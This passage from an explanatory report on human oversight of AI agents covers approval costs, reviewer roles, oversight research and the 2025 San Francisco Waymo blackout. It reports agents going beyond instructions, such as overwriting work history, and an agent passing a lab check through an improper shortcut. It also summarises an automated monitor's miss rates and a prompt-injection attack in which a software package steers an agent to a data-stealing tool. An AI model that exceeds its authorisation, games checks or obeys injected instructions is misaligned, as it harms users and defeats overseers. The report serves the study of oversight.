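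For prior approval, IMDA recommends checkpoints before four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain sum

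These are sensible starting points, but an agent that sends 500 routine emails a day would need 500 approvals under the second heading alone. Someone has to estimate whether each kind of approval is worth the time it takes.

### When review pays for itself

The inequality in the previous section compared the errors a reviewer corrects with the errors the same reviewer introduces. An organisation also has to consider how much each error costs and what it pays for the review. On average, reviewing an action pays when

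*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

*p* is the chance that the action is faulty, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a fault, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it. On the other side, *c* is the loss caused by the review and the delay, *f* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good action, and *M* is the loss caused by that mistake.

Suppose 0.5% of the manufacturer's orders are faulty and a manager catches 40% of the faults. Each review costs $3 in time and delay. The manager also wrongly rejects 2% of good orders, and each wrong rejection costs $50. This adds about $1 per review, for a total of about $4.

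| Loss avoided by catching a fault | Average benefit per review | Average cost per review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1 | about $4 | Loses about $3 |
| $2,000 | $4 | about $4 | Breaks even |
| $10,000 | $20 | about $4 | Gains about $16 |

The manufacturer should therefore ask for approval only when a bad order could cost it more than about $2,000.

*L* should include only losses that later correction would not recover. If a bad order costs $10,000 but staff could recover $9,500 by cancelling it the next day, approval in advance saves $500 more than a check the next morning. That is too little to justify a $4 review, so the review of reversible actions can usually wait until after they are taken.

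The test is least reliable for catastrophes. If a fault could lose $1 billion, this manager's review is worth an average of $400 when the chance of a fault is one in a million, but only $4 when it is one in 100 million. No company could tell those two chances apart by sampling, since ruling out even the higher one would take about three million actions without a fault. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would end the company or kill someone, because later savings cannot make up for it. For actions that risk such a loss, it is safer to set a hard limit on what the system can do and to require approval for anything close to that limit.

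Some reasons for review should not be weighed against its cost. If the bakery's owner has a right to a human decision about their credit, the lender cannot refuse because the review would cost more than the expected loss from an error. Even where money is an adequate measure, *L* has to include losses to people other than the lender. Wrongly cutting the bakery's credit might cost the lender a few hundred dollars in interest, but it might force the bakery to close.

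The test also treats *d* as fixed, although reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of faults as requests pile up. A new approval gate can therefore pass the test and still make oversight worse. Suppose the manager reviews 100 orders a day with $10,000 at risk on each, for a net gain of about $1,600. The manufacturer adds 400 orders with $2,500 at risk on each, which should gain another $400 if the manager still catches 40% of faults. If the extra work halves that share to 20%, the gain from reviewing the large orders falls to about $600, and reviewing the small orders loses about $600. The manufacturer pays for five times as many reviews, and its total gain falls to about zero. The manufacturer should test the whole workload together and remove the least valuable gates first.

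### What people do when agents ask for approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some of the best data on how people supervise agents when they can choose the method. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They were moving from approving actions in advance (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

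This may be a sensible change, but we can't tell from the data whether it made their work safer. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction. Users often interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety, including the 17% of interruptions made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. As Anthropic points out, code is unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it, so the same habits could be riskier in medicine or finance.

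Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These pauses direct the person's attention to points where the agent is uncertain, but an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The study also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would pause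 an agent about once every 125 actions. However, the classifier assessed each action separately and could have missed harm that builds up over a series of reversible steps.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company sells these agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions. Still, weighing the benefits of review against its burdens supports the same conclusion for low-stakes actions.

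People approve nearly everything coding agents ask them to. Anthropic put the figure for Claude Code at 93% in March 2026, and *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) gives its August figure as 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most requests are probably harmless. The manager in the worked example catches 40% of faults and wrongly rejects some good orders, but still approves about 98% of all orders.

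Vonk also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Plans are a good point at which to require approval because one decision affects many later actions and the person can still easily change the goal. Some of those rejections probably reflected taste more than danger. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, so the riskiest steps may still need separate approval.

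IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. It also suggests letting people edit a plan before they accept it, and requiring a written reason for decisions about high-risk actions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default. That default is sound for a payment, but owners should authorise some emergency actions in advance, such as isolating a computer that an intruder has broken into.

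IMDA's guide describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent applies similar ideas in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier, the agent can ask again. The agent also explains complicated commands in plain language. This helps people who cannot read the code, but they then depend on the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Anthropic removes its own agent's messages from what its automated reviewer reads, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision.

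### A person, a fixed rule or a second model

A fixed rule, such as a spending cap, or a second AI model can review actions instead of a person.

| Reviewer | Works well when | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The decision needs outside information, or someone affected is entitled to a human decision | Slow, expensive and less attentive as requests accumulate |
| Fixed rule | People can state the limit exactly in advance | Misses harm that nobody foresaw, and blocks reasonable exceptions |
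| Second AI model | Actions are too numerous for people and too varied for rules | May share the first model's errors, or misread what the user authorised |

IMDA recommends setting fixed rules for higher-risk actions wherever possible and enforcing them outside the agent. Telling an agent not to use a payment tool is a weaker control than removing its access to the tool. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent runs the monthly payroll at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each run, the head of human resources sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. A person therefore has to make a judgment once a month instead of once per payment. These checks would not catch a wrong salary that stayed under the transfer limit, so someone still has to check the amounts.

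Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code combines rules with a second model. A fixed list allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. The agent can also edit files inside the user's project, where people can see and reverse the changes. Most other actions go to the second model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and then reasons more carefully about any action it flags. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person must decide what to do next.

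In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the careful second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the complete system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

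In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to tidy up some work, for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A cheaper reviewer can make more actions worth reviewing. Human review lost money on the manufacturer's orders with $500 at risk. Suppose a second model checked the same orders for one cent each and performed as well as Anthropic's did on code, catching 83% of faults and wrongly blocking 0.4% of good orders. It would save about $2.08 per order and cost about 21 cents, including the cost of wrongly blocked orders.

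A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 60% of faults and their errors are independent, the pair will miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If they miss the same faults, the pair will still miss 60%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test comparing people's approval decisions with those of a model. During coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request per tester with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

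Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers may have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk, and six is a small number to generalise from. But the result gives little reason to add a routine human approval after a model has checked the action. A human reviewer would add more if they had information the model lacks, such as whether the owner of a database really wants to delete it.

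In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that could still work, in which a software package tells the agent to use a tool that secretly steals data to download files before running a test. The command looks ordinary, so a person could easily approve it too. As a defence, Willison prefers keeping agents away from data and tools they could use to cause harm if misled.

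AI developers already rely heavily on automated monitors. For example, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Business customers on several other platforms still had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Some monitors also read an agent's written reasoning or its internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text support monitors that Anthropic already runs, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

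The change occurred partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning may catch less. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Claude Code's reviewer does not read the agent's reasoning, so a drop in written reasoning should affect it less. Even so, a catch rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, so an organisation that uses a monitor in place of a person should measure it again after every upgrade.

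## Assigning oversight roles and the authority they need

A rule that someone must approve every order above $10,000 has no effect until the food manufacturer decides who that person is, what information they can see before deciding, and whether anyone will act on a refusal. The manufacturer also needs people to set the software's limits, monitor its orders, check its records and answer suppliers who complain.

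### Seven roles

At the manufacturer, whose software buys ingredients, the work might divide like this:

| Role | Working day | Must see | May change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit-setter | Writes the software's instructions, sets its spending cap and removes tools it does not need | Every tool and permission the software has, and its past failures | Permissions, caps, and which tasks the software gets | Enough experience of buying to foresee what could go wrong |
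| Approver | Answers yes or no to the orders that the software holds back | The order, the reason for it, and an outside source such as the supplier's price list | The order in question | Judging whether a purchase makes sense |
| Live monitor | Follows orders as they go out and responds to alarms | Unusual orders, and the time left to cancel each one | Can pause the software or cancel an order | Telling a fault from a busy day, and buying by hand if necessary |
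| Auditor | Picks finished orders and reconstructs how the software reached them | Full logs and original documents | Can demand a correction or a rerun | Knowing the proper method and reading logs |
| Trend analyst | Compares results over weeks and months | Error rates, overrides, complaints and prices paid | Can require new limits or ask the provider for a fix | Statistics |
| Incident lead | Runs drills and updates the contact list on quiet days, and takes charge when something goes wrong | Reports from every other role, and a list of what depends on the software | Can stop the whole system and revoke its logins without asking anyone | Deciding quickly on incomplete information |
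| Appeals reviewer | Hears from suppliers that the software has dropped | The file, and any new facts the supplier brings | Can reverse the decision and challenge the rule behind it | Knowing why each rule exists and when it should not apply |

On the morning of the storm, the live monitor might notice orders going out at prices far above last week's and pause them. The incident lead could phone two suppliers, learn that there was no real shortage, and stop all automatic buying until the afternoon. Later, the auditor would work out why the software treated a late lorry as a lost delivery, and the limit-setter would write a rule for future storms.

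A small company can give several of these roles to one person, but some combinations cause trouble. A limit-setter who also audits the results will probably overlook the same risk twice. An appeals reviewer who made the original decision has a reason to defend it. The incident lead also needs a deputy who can stop the system when the lead is asleep or otherwise unavailable.

People in one role often find problems that only someone in another role can fix. In the framework from Gaube and colleagues, an overseer who cannot reduce a risk passes it to another layer of oversight. For example, the live monitor can pause a bad order, but only the limit-setter can stop the software from placing it again. The manufacturer should write down who receives each kind of warning and how soon that person must respond.

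### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an overseer to be effective. The team, which included specialists in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, took reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight.

- **Causal power** means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider.
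- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would cause. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a badly designed job. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense.
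- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

A person who has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection form that nobody reads, lacks causal power. An option that works is still real even if it is unattractive, such as halting a whole production line.

Overseers can have the wrong intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who uses software to choose candidates for interview and must also prevent unfair decisions. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Overseers with tedious jobs may also override good outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into what makes work satisfying, suggests that designers may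 be unable to prevent ill intent but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By the same argument, an overseer who lacked any of the three when a failure occurred was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if they were contractually responsible. Several people can share moral responsibility if each of them meets the conditions.

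This argument is conceptual and doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues left this vague deliberately, because a factory and a hospital need different amounts. But an overseer could seem to meet all four conditions and still create more errors than they corrected, as the loan officer did in the earlier example. Only measuring the results would reveal this. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight is failing than for proving that it works.

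Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, offer a similar list for AI agents. Their report for Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, divides oversight into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Most of it fits inside two of the earlier conditions:

| Question about the overseer | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Do they understand what the system can do and how it fails? | Epistemic access | Knowledge |
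| Can they see what it is doing in this case? | Epistemic access | Observation |
| Can they direct how it works and restrict what it may do? | Causal power | Control |
| Can they stop or correct it in time? | Causal power | Intervention |
| Are they alert and able to act on their own decision? | Self-control | No separate component |
| Do they want to reduce the risk? | Fitting intentions | No separate component |

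Separating knowledge from observation helps because an overseer can have one without the other. An engineer may know how an agent tends to fail but see only a short summary of its work, while a new clerk may see the full log but not know which lines matter. Passi and Singh also argue that intervention depends on the other three components, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the agents they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

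The shorter list would miss a live monitor who has excellent screens and full power to stop the software, but whose bonus depends on how many orders go through. Passi and Singh recognize that working conditions matter, since they tell employers to provide time, training and authority. But all six questions are worth asking when checking a particular job.

### What overseers of AI agents do in practice

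For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks using methods that scientists would accept.

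Neither study measured what share of errors the overseers caught. Samir Passi worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. They are useful because they describe the work in detail that most writing on oversight leaves out.

**Setting limits.** The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some kept a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others accepted the default settings. One developer used an agent that another team had installed, and had no say over which model it ran on. In that company, whoever set the limits was on a different team from the people who had to deal with the results.

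The developers also planned the work with the agent. They split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They struggled to judge how much detail to give it. An agent with too little guidance guesses what the person wants, but writing out every requirement can take longer than doing the job.

The biology team faced the same choice when it designed its tests. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, helper programs and background. The project's supervisor worried that the longer version could "smuggle a solution" into the test, which would make a good result weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. A limit-setter doing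 real work can safely supply part of the solution, but an agent that does well with an expert's instructions may not do well with anyone else's.

The developers rarely watched their agents as they worked. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning, and those who looked usually just skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Even then, intervening was difficult. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

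Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers gave their agents small, quick tasks. That explanation may not hold for current agents, which can attempt much longer tasks. The interviews also do not establish that live monitoring is rare everywhere, since experienced users in Anthropic's data did interrupt Claude Code while it worked.

A case from a biology laboratory shows what a monitor should look at. An agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If this does not happen, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

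A glance at this graph can be more useful than pages of logs, but only to someone who knows how flies walk. The manufacturer could make a similar graph by plotting the flour it orders against the flour its bakeries use. But some errors don't show up in such graphs. The researcher also described an error in which every label shifts by one video frame, because two programming languages start counting from different numbers. The legs on the graph would still alternate even though the labels were wrong.

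The team examined the results and records after running its tests rather than watching its agents continuously, although Passi and Singh present this as a case of real-time monitoring. The case is good evidence for choosing a few meaningful signals, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could react to them while an agent is running.

**Auditing finished work.** The laboratory's clearest example of a hidden failure came from another fruit fly task. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the problem only when it reviewed how the agent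 had reached the answer.

An auditor who compared the answer with the expected figure would have approved the work, even though the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with different flies. The auditor therefore needs the full record and enough expertise to recognise an improper method. At the manufacturer, a fair price for flour does not prove that the software compared suppliers before buying.

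Full records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, and they warn against relying on the agent's own explanation instead.

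The developers coped with the volume by taking shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed changes for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line but could not judge Go code.

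Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Relying on tests is reasonable if a person has carefully checked what they cover, but relying on the plan is much riskier because the agent may not have followed it. The developers varied their effort with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes.

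Most people in the study set limits, approved plans and audited results for the same task. A developer who misunderstood the task when planning it would probably check the finished code against the same misunderstanding. A colleague who had not helped write the plan might notice the mistake.

These findings come from experienced people at well-resourced companies describing their own habits. The answers divide neatly into stages partly because the researchers asked what participants did before, during and after an agent's run. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to struggle more, which is plausible, but they could not test this in their interviews.

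### Taking the blame for a system's failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over what happened, while the technology's reputation stays intact. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A valve then opened to release pressure, jammed open, and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this.

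The operators faced many alarms at once and had no direct reading of the water level in the uranium core. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing that the system had too much water, they switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had built a control room that misled them, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the operators had causal power, since they could switch the pumps on or off, but lacked the epistemic access to use it well.

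Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the cause. These cases show how blame can shift, but a handful of famous accidents is not enough to estimate how often it does.

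How responsible overseers feel is a poor guide to how much control they had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI left some people with all six possible actions and restricted others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

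People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The groups with more than one action did not differ significantly from one another, and none of their choices could have prevented the final crash. An overseer can apparently feel responsible after choosing between useless options. The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so the effect may differ at work. Still, an employer should not take an overseer's willingness to accept blame as evidence that they could have prevented the failure.

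The people who were limited to one action also chose correctly more often than the others, because the AI had already removed the wrong answers. Restricting choices to two or four actions produced no significant improvement. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require an overseer at all if safety depends on leaving that person nothing to decide. An employer that keeps an overseer anyway should make clear that the person is not responsible for the choice.

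A job description often reveals a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong:

| Sign in the job description | What the overseer lacks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the person accountable for everything the system does, but lists nothing they can stop | Power | List the actions they can take without permission |
| They review summaries that the system writes about itself | Independent information | Provide the logs and original documents |
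| Oversight comes on top of a full workload | Time and attention | Reserve hours for it and reduce other duties |
| Their pay depends on how much work the system completes | A reason to object | Remove that target |
| They must justify each refusal in writing, but no approvals | Freedom to refuse | Ask for the same short explanation of both |
| They must take over in an emergency but never do the work otherwise | Current skill | Schedule regular practice |

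Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can make people more careful, but can also discourage overseers from overriding the system when they expect to have trouble justifying the override. Under the rule about written refusals, someone who suspects a fault but cannot yet prove it may approve the order to avoid the paperwork.

Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest an output before anyone relies on it. Gaube and colleagues' template for planning oversight records each overseer's authority and responsibilities separately, so the manufacturer can compare the two and check that the overseer has the power to prevent each harm they are responsible for preventing. If a power is missing, the manufacturer should either grant it or give the responsibility to someone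 who already has it.

The comparison works best with a specific failure, such as the software paying a false invoice at 2 a.m. The manufacturer can ask whether the live monitor was on duty, whether anything on the screen would have looked wrong, and whether the monitor could have blocked the payment before the money left. If any answer is no, the job description should not make the monitor responsible for that payment. The manufacturer could instead delay night-time payments until morning. The limit-setter would then be responsible for the delay, and the approver for checking the invoices.

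Some of the necessary powers depend on the provider. An auditor cannot reconstruct a bad order if the provider refuses to share the logs. Passi and Singh therefore advise deployers to adopt an agent only if the terms include access to incident records, independent assessment and rules on how long to keep data. They also want incident reports to cover work done by an improper method, even without a security breach. Under that rule, the laboratory would report the agent that measured one fly, although its answer was within the permitted margin.

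## How many systems one person can oversee

An overseer with the right authority, information and skills can still fail if too many systems need attention at the same moment. To decide how many overseers it needs, an organisation can measure two things. The arrival rate is the number of requests for help or approval per hour. The handling time is how long a person takes to deal with one, including reading the background and recording the answer. Together they give the team's utilisation, the share of its working time that requests fill:

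utilisation = (arrival rate × handling time in hours) ÷ number of people on duty

### Sizing a team

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless vehicles, each vehicle asks a remote operator for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes a minute to handle. That makes 500 requests an hour, enough to keep 8.3 people working without a pause. With 12 operators on duty, utilisation is 69%, and each operator covers about 83 vehicles. Keeping 12 people on duty day and night takes about 58 employees, if each is on duty for 35 hours a week.

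Nine operators could do the same work, but they would be busy 93% of the time, and the average wait for an answer would rise from 3 seconds to 68. Requests sometimes arrive in bunches and form a queue, which shrinks only when the team answers requests faster than they arrive. Twelve operators can answer 720 requests an hour. They can clear a queue of 20 in under six minutes if 500 requests arrive an hour, but they need nearly three hours if 713 arrive, and more bunches will arrive in that time.

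For a single operator with utilisation *u*, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average handling time, so the wait grows without limit as *u* approaches 100%. The standard Erlang C formula gives the average wait for larger teams. Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently and at random, and that handling times vary widely around their average, which is one minute here.

| Requests per hour to 12 operators | Utilisation | Average wait with 12 operators | Average wait with one operator who is equally busy |
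|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 3 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 576 | 80% | 9 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 648 | 90% | 32 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 684 | 95% | 81 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 713 | 99% | 8 minutes | 99 minutes |

Between the top and bottom rows, requests rise by 43% and the wait for one of the 12 operators grows more than 150-fold. The last column shows why putting operators in one large team helps, compared with giving each a separate group of vehicles.

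### When every vehicle asks at once

Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and every vehicle in the invented fleet sends four help requests an hour. The team receives 4,000 requests an hour and can answer 720. After 30 minutes, 2,000 requests have arrived, the operators have answered 360, and 1,640 are waiting. If the team answers them in order, the newest request will wait more than two hours.

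In that calculation, a vehicle can send new requests while an earlier one is waiting. If each vehicle instead stands still until it gets an answer, the queue grows more slowly, because a stationary vehicle meets no new traffic lights. After 30 minutes, about 710 vehicles would be standing, and the last to join the queue would wait about an hour. Even if the power came back at that point, the operators would need almost two more hours to clear the queue.

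Erlang C does not predict this surge because it assumes that requests are independent, which they are not during a power cut. In normal conditions, chance would produce a minute with 20 or more requests about once every 40 hours. The power cut produces about 67 in the first minute. A failure in anything else the vehicles share, such as a mobile network, a map or a software update, could have a similar effect. A company that sizes its team from the records of ordinary weeks will have too few people when such a failure happens.

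### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

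Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to California's public utilities regulator. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

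*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the same hours from the city's side. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. got stuck behind a disabled Waymo car. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At 5:32 the city had told robotaxi companies to avoid that area, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.

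Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie gave up on the usual channels and texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck. The texts continued for three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

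According to Waymo, 829 vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, so some stopped more than once. Several reports incorrectly said that more than 1,500 vehicles stalled. Waymo adds that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or how many cars were stopped at the same time, which would be the best measures of the queue.

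The disruption continued after the service was suspended. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., because cars already on the road still had to get through dark intersections or find somewhere to park. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The true total was probably higher, since staff had to put more urgent work ahead of reporting. But the blackout would have strained the city even without robotaxis, as emergency calls were about 40% above average and most were unrelated to the vehicles.

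### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Three days after the blackout, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car, but with hundreds of cars in the same blackout, it created more work than the remote staff could do.

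Waymo says a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can react sooner. It says staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which updates the cars and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

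Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account largely supports this, although the software did generate the requests. Koopman thinks the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble, which by Waymo's timeline would have been about 55 minutes before it did. According to the city's timeline, firefighters found the car at the substation soon after 2:20 p.m., which was a sign of trouble.

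An earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, had also given some warning. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that extra staff could not have helped the cars remotely if the blackout had also cut wireless communications. Smith also suspects that companies in the industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests once these exceed their capacity, which can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators freed them may have mattered.

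### What a staffing ratio shows

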